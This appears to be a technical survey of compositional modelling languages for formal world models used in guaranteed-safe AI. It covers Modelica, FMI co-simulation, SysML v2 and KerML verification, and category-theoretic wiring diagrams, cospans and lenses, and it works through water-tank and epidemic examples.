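# Compositional and Category-Theoretic Languages for Formal World Models

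## What is a formal world model, and why build one from parts?

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its environment can behave, precise enough for a computer to check proofs about it. The system might be a braking controller, a power grid or an AI agent with permission to act. The environment is whatever affects the system or is affected by it. In machine learning, "world model" usually means, more loosely, a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. Such a network may predict very well even if no one can prove anything about it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are "formally analyzable" as well as predictive.

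A current small-scale example is *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which provides models, tests and proofs for 25 public games. Language-model agents built the models, and the proofs are in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Games are an easy case because their rules are already a program. Modelling the effects of AI systems on their surroundings is harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

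### The model, the specification and the verifier

The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a formal world model one of three components in a family of approaches it calls "guaranteed safe AI". The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which is an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

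The specification is often a bound on a probability, because few real systems can rule out harm altogether. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, which funds work on modelling languages, goes a step further. In the call for proposals ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the world model is a whole class of probabilistic models, and correctness means that the bound holds for every one of them. Write 𝓜 for the class and ε for the risk that society will accept. The claim to prove about a controller is then

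for every model M in 𝓜, the probability of harm under M ≤ ε.

The class protects against errors in the numbers. If engineers cannot agree whether a valve sticks once in a thousand operations or once in five thousand, the class includes both rates and the proof must hold for both.

A proof "relative to the world model" deduces its conclusions from premises that the model supplies. If the modellers left out a leaking pipe, a certificate that the floor will stay dry can contain a valid proof and still be wrong. Checking whether the model matches the world takes measurement and engineering judgement, and further proofs cannot settle it.

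A recent example of this comes from software. In April 2026 a programmer tested a version of the compression library zlib that had a Lean proof of correctness. The proved code showed no memory errors across 105 million runs, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, which the proof assumed was correct.

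### A water tank

Consider a tank that holds 100 litres, with time going in steps of one minute. In each minute a pump adds either 6 litres or nothing, and the users draw between 0 and 4 litres. A sensor reports the level with an error of at most 2 litres. A controller reads the sensor at the start of the minute and runs the pump if the reading is below 50. Write x for the level at the start of the minute, e for the sensor's error, y for the reading, u for the water pumped and d for the water drawn. Then:

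- reading: y = x + e, where −2 ≤ e ≤ 2
- pump: u = 6 if y < 50, otherwise u = 0
- next level: x′ = x + u − d, where 0 ≤ d ≤ 4

These three lines are a world model. A natural specification is that the level always stays between 0 and 100. If the tank starts half full, the controller meets this specification, and we can prove it one component at a time, using contracts between the components.

The state of a system is what one must know about the present to work out what can happen next. Here the state is one number, the level. If the controller waited for two low readings in a row before starting the pump, the state would also include the previous reading.

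A change of state is deterministic when current conditions allow only one next state. For example, if the level is 60, the pump is off and users draw exactly 3, the next level is 57. Change is random when current conditions give each possible next state a probability, as they would if a year of meter readings had shown how often users draw each amount. It is nondeterministic when current conditions give only a set of possible next states, without probabilities.

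The tank above is nondeterministic in two places, the draw and the sensor error, because the model specifies only a range for each. Suppose the level is 49. The reading can be anything from 47 to 51, so the pump may or may not run. If it runs, the next level is between 51 and 55; if it stays off, between 45 and 49. A proof has to cover all of these levels. Treating all sensor errors as equally likely would add a claim about the sensor that might be false.

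### Syntax, semantics and composition

A person can work from three equations on a whiteboard, but a proof checker needs a language with both a syntax and a semantics. The syntax is the set of legal expressions, which may be text or diagrams. The semantics is the rule that assigns each expression its meaning, which is an object in some mathematical domain, such as a function or a set of possible histories. In 2004, Harel and Rumpe blamed the confusion around modelling languages, especially the Unified Modeling Language, a family of diagrams for software design, on a failure to keep syntax and semantics apart. *Development Use Cases for Semantics Driven Modeling Languages* argues that designers should pick the semantics to suit the intended use and let it guide the syntax, rather than design the syntax first and decide later what it means.

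A language for building models out of smaller models also needs rules of composition that specify which models can be joined and how. In its call, ARIA asks for several kinds of composition. The behaviour of one system may set the parameters of another. Two systems may run at the same time and have to agree at a shared boundary. A system may switch between modes, such as normal operation and emergency shutdown.

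The property that designers of these languages are after is compositionality. Write ⟦P⟧ for the meaning of an expression P. A semantics is compositional if

⟦P joined to Q⟧ = ⟦P⟧ joined to ⟦Q⟧.

"Joined" stands for a different operation on each side. On the left it acts on expressions, for instance by drawing a wire from one box to another. On the right it acts on mathematical objects, and the designer of the language has to supply it. Philosophers and linguists study the same principle in human languages. The general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), which follows the logician Richard Montague, is

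m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)),

where m assigns meanings. For every rule F that builds an expression there has to be a matching operation G that builds its meaning.

The sensor and the controller of the tank make a small worked case. Let the meaning of the sensor be the map that takes a level x to the set of readings from x − 2 to x + 2, and let the meaning of the controller be the map that takes a reading to "on" or "off". To join two such maps, collect every command that some possible reading leads to. The result is a map from levels to sets of commands:

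- below 48 litres, the command is "on"
- from 48 up to but not including 52, it may be either
- at 52 or above, it is "off"

The calculation used only the two meanings, not the sensor's internal workings or the tank's size. An engineer can therefore replace the sensor with any other that has the same meaning, and every proof about the whole still holds. For example, an ultrasonic gauge can replace a float if it has the same error bound.

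### Why a single large model fails

A single model is enough for one tank, but a single model of a larger system can have too many states to examine. Measured to the nearest litre, the tank has about 100 states. Ten components with 100 states each have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, because every state of one component can occur together with every state of the others. A program that examined a billion joint states a second would need about 3,000 years to get through them, whereas examining each component separately would involve only 1,000 states in total.

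A system's number of joint states depends more on how many components it has than on how many states each component has. The lecture notes *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) give the example of ten processes with ten states each, which have 10¹⁰ joint states. Doubling the states per process raises the total to about 10¹³, whereas doubling the number of processes raises it to 10²⁰. Computer scientists call this rapid growth the state explosion problem.

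Some systems with more than 10²⁰ states can still be verified, however. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) reported that methods that list states one by one could then handle at most 10⁸ reachable states. They got past 10²⁰ by storing whole sets of states as compact logical diagrams. This method depends on the system having a repetitive structure that the diagrams can exploit, as in the simple pipeline circuit they verified.

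*Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) reports that model checking had handled systems with 10¹²⁰ states in favourable cases, and that engineers had used it on an aircraft controller and on parts of industrial bus standards. The paper still names the monolithic transition relation, a single diagram of how the entire system moves, as the main bottleneck, because its size can grow exponentially with the number of equations that define it. It describes two kinds of remedy. The software can keep a separate diagram for each component and combine only the results of each step, or the engineer can verify each component in isolation, under stated assumptions about the rest, and infer the properties of the whole.

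Another reason to build a model from parts is that it is easier to maintain. Models of real systems change all the time, and ARIA asks for languages in which a small change to one component requires only a small change to the proof about the whole system. With an undivided model, a new pump may mean starting the proof again.

### What joining the parts does not remove

Parts can still interact to produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. A pump that adds 6 litres a minute can be working as intended and still make a half-full tank overflow in the ninth minute, if it stays on and nobody draws water. Studying the pump alone won't reveal the overflow, because it depends on the size of the tank and how people use the water.

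Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, call such surprises generative effects. Their first example uses three points, here labelled a, b and c. In one system, a is connected to b and c stands alone. In another, b is connected to c and a stands alone. Neither system connects a to c, but the two combined do, through b. Fong and Spivak imagine the points as people and the connections as routes of infection, with two local authorities each holding part of the record. Each authority may find no route from the infected person to the vulnerable one in its own records, even though the combined records contain one.

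Whether the compositionality equation holds here depends on what we take the meaning of a system to be. If the meaning is the full list of connections, the equation holds, because we can merge the two lists and add whatever connections follow. If the meaning is only the yes-or-no answer about a and c, no rule of combination can work. In the example, the rule would have to combine "no" and "no" into "yes", but for two systems without any connections it would have to combine "no" and "no" into "no". Fong and Spivak note that the only remedy is a more detailed observation that includes b.

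Berezin and colleagues run into the same difficulty in logic. Put in terms of machines, their counterexample concerns two components that share a switch. One works if the switch is on or its backup is running. The other works if the switch is off or its own backup is running. Each can work with its backup idle if the switch is in the right position, but no position lets both work with both backups idle. An engineer who deletes the switch from each description before joining the descriptions would wrongly conclude that the pair needs no backup.

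A component's interface is the set of variables through which it and other things affect each other. The modeller has to choose these variables, and they must include everything that matters to the component's neighbours. If two pumps share a fuse that appears in neither interface, composing the two models will be mathematically correct but will miss that a blown fuse stops both pumps.

### Categories and functors

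Many of the newer modelling languages borrow their vocabulary from category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with composition. A category consists of things and processes that lead from one thing to another. If one process ends where another starts, doing the first and then the second is also a process in the category. *Physics, Topology, Logic and Computation* (2009) describes categories in which the things are physical systems and the processes are changes of their states, and others in which the things are data types and the processes are programs.

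The first rule is that every thing has a process that does nothing to it. The second is that grouping makes no difference, so "f then g" followed by h is the same as f followed by "g then h". An hour of running the tank is sixty one-minute processes in a row, and grouping them into two half-hours or six ten-minute blocks gives the same result.

A functor is a translation from one category to another that respects composition:

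F(f then g) = F(f) then F(g).

This has the same form as the compositionality equation, with expressions in one category and their meanings in the other. In category-theoretic terms, a compositional semantics is a functor from syntax to semantics, an idea that *Applied Category Theory for Genomics* (2020) traces to Lawvere's work of 1963.

A translation can preserve one structure but not another. In the example of the three points, adding connections to a system can change the answer about a and c from no to yes but never from yes to no, so this translation from systems to answers preserves the ordering of systems from fewer connections to more. It does not preserve joining, as the two local authorities found. Calling a modelling language compositional therefore means little unless one names the ways of joining for which the equation holds.

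## What do Modelica, SysML and other engineering languages already provide?

Engineers already build large models out of smaller ones, mostly without category theory. Many of them model the physics of a system in Modelica, a language in which each component is a set of equations. They describe the system's design in SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, which records what the parts are, how they connect, which modes they pass through and which requirements they have to meet. Another standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), lets simulators from different software makers run together.

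### Components as equations

A Modelica component consists of equations that relate its variables, with no fixed inputs or outputs, whereas a component in many simulation tools computes outputs from inputs. The equation for a resistor, v = R·i, gives the current if the rest of the circuit fixes the voltage, and the voltage if the rest fixes the current. Engineers call this kind of model acausal. The Modelica Association, which develops the language, describes Modelica models as differential, algebraic and discrete equations that nobody has to solve by hand for a particular variable.

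Components meet at connectors. A connector usually has a potential variable, such as pressure, voltage or temperature, and a flow variable, such as the volume of water or the electric current that passes through. When an engineer writes `connect(a, b)`, the compiler adds two equations to the model:

- the potentials are equal: p₁ = p₂
- the flows sum to zero: q₁ + q₂ = 0

A flow is positive by convention when it enters a component, so whatever leaves one component enters the other. *What's inside a connector?* compares the second equation to Kirchhoff's current law for electrical circuits and notes that it works equally well for heat, fluids and mechanical force.

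Under the Modelica Association's *Chapter 9 Connectors and Connections*, the compiler gathers all the variables that meet at a point into a connection set before it generates the equations. It can't translate each connection separately because, if a third component joins the same point, the flow equation becomes q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 0, which replaces the earlier one.

A Modelica user's guide from the software company Altair explains where these equations come from. The designer of a connector writes the balance equations for a small volume at the joint and shrinks the volume to zero. A joint without volume can't store heat, so all the heat that flows in must flow out, and everything that touches it has the same temperature.

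Models of moving fluids need a further kind of variable, the stream variable, for properties the fluid carries with it, such as heat content. Where several streams meet, the mixture's heat content per kilogram is an average weighted by the flows. If nothing flows, all the weights are zero and any value satisfies the equations. The Modelica Association requires only that a solution satisfy the balance equations, but recommends a formula for picking one value. Two tools could therefore both follow the standard and report different values for the same motionless fluid.

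### From equations to a simulation

Consider a tank with floor area A and an opening in its base. Write h for the water level, p for the pressure at the base and q for the flow into the tank through the opening. With ρ for the density of water and g for gravity, the tank's equations are:

- A · dh/dt = q
- p = ρ · g · h

These are two equations for three unknowns. The missing equation has to come from whatever an engineer attaches to the opening.

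Suppose a pipe connects two such tanks. The pipe has a pressure and a flow at each end. Its two equations make the flows at its ends sum to zero and the flow through it proportional to the difference in pressure. The compiler first flattens the model, replacing the nested components with one list of equations and giving every variable a full name such as `tank1.h`. The list has ten equations in ten unknowns, with four equations from the tanks, two from the pipe and four from the two connections.

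The compiler then pairs each equation with an unknown that the equation can determine, and orders the pairs so that every value is computed before it is needed. At each step, the solver starts with the two levels, which are the states. It computes the pressures from the levels, the flow through the pipe from the pressures, and the rate at which each level changes from the flow. It then moves a small step forward in time and repeats the calculation. If some equations depend on one another's results, the compiler groups them and the solver solves them together.

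Now remove the pipe and join the two openings directly. To keep the water moving, let a tap pour water into the first tank at a rate F. The equations are:

- A₁ · dh₁/dt = F + q₁ and A₂ · dh₂/dt = q₂
- p₁ = ρ · g · h₁ and p₂ = ρ · g · h₂
- p₁ = p₂ and q₁ + q₂ = 0

There are still six equations and six unknowns, but the sorting fails. The levels determine both pressures, so p₁ = p₂ can't be used to solve for either, and the remaining equations don't determine the flow between the tanks. The equation p₁ = p₂ now constrains the states by forcing h₁ = h₂, so the connected system has one independent state, although each tank had one of its own.

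The way out is to differentiate the constraint. If the levels are always equal, they must also change at the same rate, so (F + q₁)/A₁ = q₂/A₂. Together with q₁ + q₂ = 0 this gives

dh₁/dt = dh₂/dt = F / (A₁ + A₂).

If the floor areas are 1 and 3 square metres and the tap delivers 4 litres a minute, both levels rise by 1 millimetre a minute, and 3 of the 4 litres pass through the joint each minute.

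A system that mixes rates of change with ordinary algebraic equations is a differential-algebraic system. Its index is the number of times one has to differentiate equations before every unknown has an explicit rate of change. The model with the pipe has index 1, which standard solvers handle well, but the model with the direct joint has index 2, which many of them don't handle well. Modelica compilers lower the index automatically, commonly with an algorithm that Constantinos Pantelides published in 1988. The algorithm determines which equations to differentiate by looking at which variables occur in each equation. The compiler usually keeps the original constraint alongside its derivative, because small numerical errors could let the levels drift apart if it kept only the derivative. It then treats one of the two levels as an ordinary unknown instead of a state.

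Both tank models were valid, and neither constrained its tank's level. Starting levels of 1 metre and 2 metres are possible for the separate tanks but not for the joined pair, and a tool will typically reject or override one of them. Real water would flow rapidly from one tank to the other, and an engineer who wants to model that flow has to put the pipe back. If the pipe is short and wide, the levels even out so fast that the solver needs very small steps or a special method.

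Whether Modelica is compositional therefore depends on what we take a tank to mean. If a tank means the set of all histories of h, p and q that satisfy its equations, we can join two tanks by keeping the pairs of histories that also satisfy the connection equations. Wiring diagrams formalize this idea. If a tank instead means the simulation code compiled from those equations, we can't join two tanks by running their programs together, because each program updates the level from a given flow and neither supplies that flow.

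### Joining simulators as black boxes

Often the equations are not available. A carmaker may buy an engine from one supplier and a gearbox from another, each with a simulator whose equations the supplier keeps secret. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), which the Modelica Association also maintains, defines a common package format for such simulators, called a functional mock-up unit. The package contains compiled code and a file that lists the variables. In co-simulation, each unit includes its own solver. A coordinating program sets the inputs of every unit, advances each one by a time step, reads the outputs and passes them to the connected units.

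Between exchanges a unit doesn't know what the others are doing, and in the simplest schemes it treats its inputs as constant. The result can then depend on the length of the step and on which unit goes first. Take two tanks with floor areas of 1 square metre, joined by a pipe that carries 1 cubic metre a minute for every metre of difference in level. Tank 1 starts at 2 metres and tank 2 starts empty. Each simulator contains one tank, receives the level of the other and works out the flow through the pipe for itself. If they exchange levels once a minute, the results after the first minute are:

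| Order of exchange | Level in tank 1 (m) | Level in tank 2 (m) | Total water (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact solution | 1.135 | 0.865 | 2.000 |
| both at once | 0.736 | 1.264 | 2.000 |
| tank 1 first | 0.736 | 0.465 | 1.201 |
| tank 2 first | 1.535 | 1.264 | 2.799 |

When both simulators advance at once, the levels swap places, which would never happen in the real tanks. When tank 1's simulator advances first, 0.8 cubic metres of water disappear, because the two simulators compute different flows through the same pipe. Keeping this order but exchanging levels every six seconds cuts the loss to about 0.09 cubic metres. Each simulator solved its own equations exactly, so all of the error comes from the exchange.

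FMI leaves the step size and the order in which units run to the coordinating program, so a set of units and a diagram of their connections don't determine a single behavior until someone also specifies how to run them. Unlike Modelica components, the units have fixed inputs and outputs. Two tanks that each take a flow and return a pressure can't be joined directly at the base, because neither would provide the flow the other needs. The coordinating program can't work out the flow itself, because it has no access to the equations it would have to differentiate.

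A more practical limit of FMI version 2 is that it restricts structured data. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (2026), which runs tests written in SysML against engineers' simulation models, reports that these restrictions prevent tests of realistic message-based interfaces. It suggests either moving to version 3 or splitting each message into simple variables.

### SysML version 2 and its kernel

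SysML is the usual language in industry for describing the design of complex systems. *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models* (Molnár, Graics and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version lacked precise semantics, its tools worked poorly together, and diagrams describing the same information often failed to fit together. A team began work on the second version in December 2017. The Object Management Group (OMG), the industry body that maintains the standard, announced the final adoption of the second version in July 2025 and published it that September, along with the *Kernel Modeling Language* (2025), or KerML, the language it is built on.

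KerML has three layers. The Root layer provides the syntax. The Core layer defines types and their features and gives them a meaning in first-order logic. The Kernel layer adds behaviours, connections and other concepts, most of them defined through a library written in KerML itself. SysML v2 refines these concepts into the parts, ports, states and requirements that engineers work with.

The meaning of a KerML model is a rule for classifying things. In an example from Chapter 8, "Semantics", of Wagner's *Understanding KerML and SysML v2* (2026), a model declares that a car has at most one driver. An interpretation lists the cars, the people and which person drives which car, and it fits the model if no car has more than one driver. KerML treats behaviour the same way. A model of a hotel stay classifies completed stays, each made up of actions such as booking, checking in and paying.

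This makes it possible to check a finished record against a model. Wagner reports that Conrad Bock, one of the main authors of KerML, regards this as the semantics' main purpose. The semantics does not specify how a computer should run the model to produce a record. Wagner finds the aim too narrow, because engineers also want to check that a model is consistent and prove that it has certain properties. That would require KerML to define when an interpretation makes a formula true, which version 1 does not do. Wagner also notes that only the Core layer has a formal semantics of this kind, and that KerML and SysML v2 don't distinguish the gradual change of a physical system from the sudden changes of a digital one.

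OMG lists 21 unresolved issues in KerML, and some of them matter for proofs. An invariant in KerML must be true whenever someone evaluates it, but the model need not specify when that happens. A tank model could include an invariant that the level never exceeds 100 litres and still permit an overflow between two evaluations. The Core layer has no model of time, so KerML defines the difference between an input and an output only informally. As the standard now stands, the statement `first f1 then f2` does not require f1 to happen before f2 unless the model also restricts how many occurrences each end links to.

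### Translating SysML into provers and model checkers

SysML v2 doesn't specify how to run a model, so anyone who wants to verify a model's behaviour has to translate it into a language that does. Molnár and colleagues describe five tools that analyse SysML v2 models in different ways, each handling only some of the language's elements. Gamma translates parts whose behaviour is a state machine into input for four existing model checkers. Imandra translates models into a subset of the programming language OCaml so that its prover can reason about them.

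The examples are small. One is a water tank that must hold at least 1,000 litres. Its height may be between 10 and 100 centimetres, and its width and length may each be between 1 and 1.1 metres. The tool SysMD calculates that the height must be at least 82.6 centimetres, since the largest possible floor area is 1.21 square metres. Another is a light switch with two flags, "is on" and "is off", exactly one of which should always be true. A model checker finds a counterexample in the initial state. Both flags begin as false, and the model doesn't set the "is off" flag until someone has turned the switch on and off again, a mistake that is easy to overlook in a design review. The largest example with a reported size is a traffic light, whose behaviour Imandra divides into 174 regions.

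The Italian research institute FBK has since rewritten its tool under the name *SAWS²*. It still covers a fragment of SysML v2, which it translates into input for three other tools: a model checker, a checker for contracts between components, and a safety analysis tool.

*Combining SysML V2 and BIP to Model and Verify CPS Interactions* (Khelifati, Hammad and Boukala-Ioualalen, 2025) addresses a gap in SysML v2, where a connection between three parts doesn't specify whether all three must act together or whether one may send a message that the others can miss. The researchers translate only ports, parts, states and connections into BIP, a framework that gives each kind of interaction an exact rule. They used this method to find and resolve deadlocks, states where every component waits for another, in a model of a drone swarm. The translation is still done by hand.

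Kausch, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) give a more demanding proof in *Model-driven development for functional correctness of avionics systems*. They extended SysML v2 with components that react to streams of messages, and built a generator that turns such models into theorems for the proof assistant Isabelle. They applied this to an aircraft data link that sends packets in four priority classes, in cycles of 100 milliseconds, and proved that low-priority packets keep getting through however many high-priority packets arrive. No finite test can establish this, because a packet that has not yet gone out might still go out later. Their method is also compositional under refinement, meaning that if engineers replace each component with a more detailed version that refines it, the new system refines the old one.

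*Towards Verifiability Aware Variability Modeling using SysML v2* (2026) notes that earlier work with Isabelle showed that such methods are feasible in realistic avionics settings, and that theorem provers offer more assurance than other formal methods. Public software is less mature. MontiCore's *A Semantically Well-Founded Full Parser for the SysML v2* lists its Isabelle connection under "Coming Soon". In April 2026 a programmer published *verified-mbse*, a Lean library for spacecraft design that defines the meaning of SysML v2 models in type theory, the logic underlying Lean. Engineers can also attach contracts to the components of a SysML v2 model, as in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026).

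Language models can now help write SysML. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft a SysML v2 model from an English description. They run a conformance checker on the draft and return the errors to the language model until none remain. They tested this on 151 descriptions with four language models. The checker guarantees that the result is legal SysML v2, but not that it describes the right system.

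The established translations to Modelica support simulation rather than proof. OMG has standards for turning SysML models into Modelica and for adding physical simulation to SysML. A simulation follows one history from one starting point, so it can't prove that a property holds for every history from every permitted start. Model checkers for finite state machines can't prove this directly for differential equations, because a continuous variable has infinitely many possible values.

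### Can these languages express probabilistic models?

ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (March 2024) described Modelica and DTDL as "not adequate to express or version-control probabilistic models of real-world systems" and gave this as a reason to develop a new language. DTDL, the Digital Twins Definition Language, is Microsoft's format for describing digital twins, which are digital counterparts of particular physical objects. A DTDL description of a tank can list its capacity, the level its sensor reports, the commands its pump accepts and the other tanks it feeds. It has no place for the equation that governs the level, so it can't express even a deterministic model of how the tank behaves.

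The case of Modelica is less clear-cut because its standard library contains generators of random noise. An engineer can run a model a thousand times with different noise and count the overflows. But each run still solves ordinary equations, and the probability exists only in the engineer's count. If none of 1,000 runs overflows, the true chance of an overflow could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The count also assumes one distribution of the noise, whereas ARIA wants bounds that hold for a whole class of models. ARIA was right that Modelica doesn't meet its need for a language in which the meaning of a model is itself probabilistic.

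SysML v2, which ARIA did not mention and which was still a draft at the time, has moved some way in this direction. In June 2025 OMG published Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM), a standard vocabulary for describing uncertainty in models. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) builds PSUM into SysML v2. In its model of a car's adaptive cruise control, the designer marks the radar as a source of uncertainty because something may block it. The designer then marks as uncertain the step from waiting for a signal to making a decision, and records a high risk of collision if the signal doesn't arrive.

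Zhang and colleagues applied the extension to seven published cases. It lets engineers record where uncertainty comes from, how large it is and whether more information could reduce it. But engineers who record the chance that something blocks the radar still need a rule for computing the chance of a collision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their extension could support such calculations, but note that this still needs evidence.

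ARIA's complaint about version control is harder to accept. Modelica and DTDL models are text files, so tools such as Git can track changes to them. SysML v2 also has a standard interface for shared repositories that work like Git. Molnár and colleagues propose storing verification tasks and their results in the same repository as the model. Imandra can compare two versions of a model by behaviour rather than by text. After one change to the traffic light, it showed that only two regions of behaviour had changed.

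The complaint is more justified for proofs. *Incremental and Formal Verification of SysML Models* points out that model checking is not naturally incremental, so after a change, engineers normally have to redo even the proofs about unaffected parts. A repository can store the old proofs, but it can't be used to determine which of them still hold unless the language is compositional.

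## How do wiring diagrams give a composed system an exact meaning?

A wiring diagram specifies how components connect but not what is inside them. The same diagram can join three water tanks or three suppliers' engine models, if each component fits its box. Category theorists treat the diagram as an operation that takes the components and returns one system. The result depends only on the diagram and the components, whereas the result of an FMI co-simulation also depends on the order its units run in.

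### Diagrams as operations

For every interface I, write Sys(I) for the set of systems that have that interface. Consider a diagram w whose n boxes have the interfaces I₁, …, Iₙ and whose outer border has the interface J. Its meaning is a function that takes one system for each box and returns a system for the border:

Sys(w): Sys(I₁) × … × Sys(Iₙ) → Sys(J).

Diagrams can also go inside diagrams. An engineer can draw a pumping station as a diagram, put it into one box of a city's water network and then erase the border of that box, which leaves a single larger diagram. Interfaces and diagrams with this kind of substitution form an operad. An algebra over the operad is a choice of Sys that respects substitution:

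Sys(w ∘ (v₁, …, vₙ)) = Sys(w) ∘ (Sys(v₁) × … × Sys(vₙ)).

On the left, we put the diagrams v₁, …, vₙ into the boxes of w and assemble everything at once. On the right, we assemble each pumping station first and then connect the finished stations. Both sides must give the same system.

One operad can have several algebras. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, put general differential equations into the boxes in one algebra and linear ones in another, and used both to describe tanks joined by pipes. A translation T from one algebra, Sys, to another, Sys′, respects the diagrams if

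T(Sys(w)(A₁, …, Aₙ)) = Sys′(w)(T(A₁), …, T(Aₙ)).

Joining systems and then translating the whole gives the same result as translating each system and then joining the translations. Researchers in this field call a statement of this kind a compositionality theorem.

### Gluing along shared parts

A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. In a model of an epidemic the tokens are people. Let S, I, H and R be the numbers of people who are susceptible, infected, in hospital and recovered. An infection model needs one transition, in which an infected person meets a susceptible one and both end up infected. A hospital model needs two, for admission and recovery:

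- infection: S + I → 2I, with rate constant β
- admission: I → H, with rate constant η
- recovery: H → R, with rate constant ρ

Chemists turn such a net into differential equations with the law of mass action. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, writes it as

v(x) = Σ r(τ) · (t(τ) − s(τ)) · x^s(τ),

where the sum runs over the transitions τ. Here x lists the amounts in all the places, r(τ) is the rate constant, and s(τ) and t(τ) count the tokens that the transition takes and returns. The last factor multiplies together the amounts of everything the transition takes. Infection takes one S and one I, so it happens at the rate βSI, and each infection lowers S by one and raises I by one.

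To make a net open, the modeller adds ports and specifies which place each port exposes. The infection net might expose S and I, and the hospital net I and H. An undirected wiring diagram connects the ports at junctions. Here it sends the two ports for "infected" to the same junction, and its outer border might expose only H. Joining the nets then means putting them side by side and merging the two places called "infected". The combined rate equations are:

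- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − ηI
- dH/dt = ηI − ρH
- dR/dt = ρH

We can reach these equations by merging the nets and applying the law of mass action to all three transitions, or by deriving each net's equations separately and then adding the two rates for I. *A Compositional Framework for Reaction Networks* (2017) proves that the two routes always agree by constructing a functor from open Petri nets with rates to open systems of differential equations.

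Two constructions make the gluing precise. A cospan is a pair of maps into a common object. In Baez and Courser's *Structured Cospans* (2019), an open Petri net P with ports a on the left and b on the right is a diagram

L(a) → P ← L(b),

where L turns a set of ports into a net that has those places and no transitions. The arrows specify the place behind each port. Composition uses a pushout, the general construction for merging two objects along a part they share and nowhere else. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (2022) allows any number of arrows into P, so that an epidemic model can have as many interfaces as it needs.

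In a decorated cospan, the object in the middle is only a set of places or variables, and the modeller attaches the net or the equations to it as extra data. The designer of the language must also supply a rule for combining the data. For differential equations, the usual rule is to add the rates at a shared variable, which Baez calls "a nontrivial decision". This rule works in mechanics, where forces add, and in chemistry, where several reactions can produce the same molecule. *Structured versus Decorated Cospans* (2021) finds structured cospans simpler where both are available. Systems of differential equations seem to require decorated cospans, though nobody has proved this.

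Adding rates is correct only if the two models describe different processes. Suppose 990 people are susceptible and 10 are infected, with β = 0.0005 and η = 0.2 per day. Each day brings 4.95 new infections and 2 hospital admissions, so the number of infected people grows by 2.95 a day. If the infection model already removed people who go to hospital, the joined model would subtract the 2 admissions twice and wrongly predict growth of 0.95 a day, even though every step of the composition was correct.

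The joined model also produces an epidemic peak, which neither part does alone. In the infection net, the number of infected people rises as long as anyone is susceptible, and in the hospital net it only falls. In the joined model, it rises while βS is greater than η, that is, while more than 400 people are susceptible, and then falls.

### Directed wiring

Many engineered components have definite inputs and outputs. A Moore machine has a set of states, a readout that computes the output from the state, and an update that computes the next state from the current state and input. Its interface is a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs.

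A lens rewires this interface into a new one with inputs I′ and outputs O′. It consists of two maps:

- f: O → O′ carries outputs outward
- g: I′ × O → I carries inputs inward, and may use the current outputs

Applied to a machine with state s, the lens gives a new machine with the same states:

- new readout: f(readout(s))
- new update: update(g(i′, readout(s)), s)

Because g can use the outputs, a lens can feed one component's output to another. The tank, sensor and controller from the water example can each be a Moore machine, with one step per minute. As before, x is the level, y the reading, u the water pumped, d the water drawn and e the sensor's error:

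| Component | State and output | Inputs | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| tank | x | u, d | x + u − d |
| sensor | y | x, e | x + e |
| controller | u | y | 6 if y < 50, otherwise 0 |

Side by side, they form one machine with the state (x, y, u). The outer inputs are d and e, and the outer output is the level. The lens is therefore f(x, y, u) = x, with a map g that sends u and d to the tank, x and e to the sensor, and y to the controller. Substituting into the formula gives a single update rule:

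(x, y, u) → (x + u − d, x + e, 6 if y < 50 and otherwise 0).

This system differs slightly from the one we started with. A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, so the sensor and the controller each add a delay of a minute, and the pump now responds to the level of two minutes earlier. If the tank starts half full, the original controller keeps the level between 44 and 58 litres, and the delayed one keeps it between 36 and 70. Both meet the specification of 0 to 100, but a 60-litre tank could overflow with the delayed controller and not with the original.

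Because of the delays, no output depends on itself at the same instant, however many loops the wiring contains, so the next state always exists and is unique. A modeller who wants the original behaviour can move the sensor and the controller into the lens, since g may be any function. If g((d, e), x) is the pair (6 if x + e < 50 and otherwise 0, d), the tank alone follows the original rule. Both models have an exact meaning, but the modeller has to know which one matches the hardware.

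*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) gives a smaller example, joining two machines that each count from 0 to 1 and start again. The second machine advances only when the first shows 1, so the pair counts from 0 to 3. For continuous time, the update returns a rate of change instead of a next state, as in the systems that *Networks of open systems* (2017) compares with wiring diagrams.

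### Maps between systems

Engineers also need to relate one model to another. They replace a detailed model with a simpler one, or check that a new version still does what the old one did. A map between Moore machines makes such a relation exact. It translates the states of machine 1 into states of machine 2 by a function m, and translates outputs and inputs as well. For every state s and input i, it has to satisfy

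m(update₁(i, s)) = update₂(i translated, m(s)),

and the outputs have to match in the same way. Taking a step and then translating must lead to the same state as translating and then taking a step.

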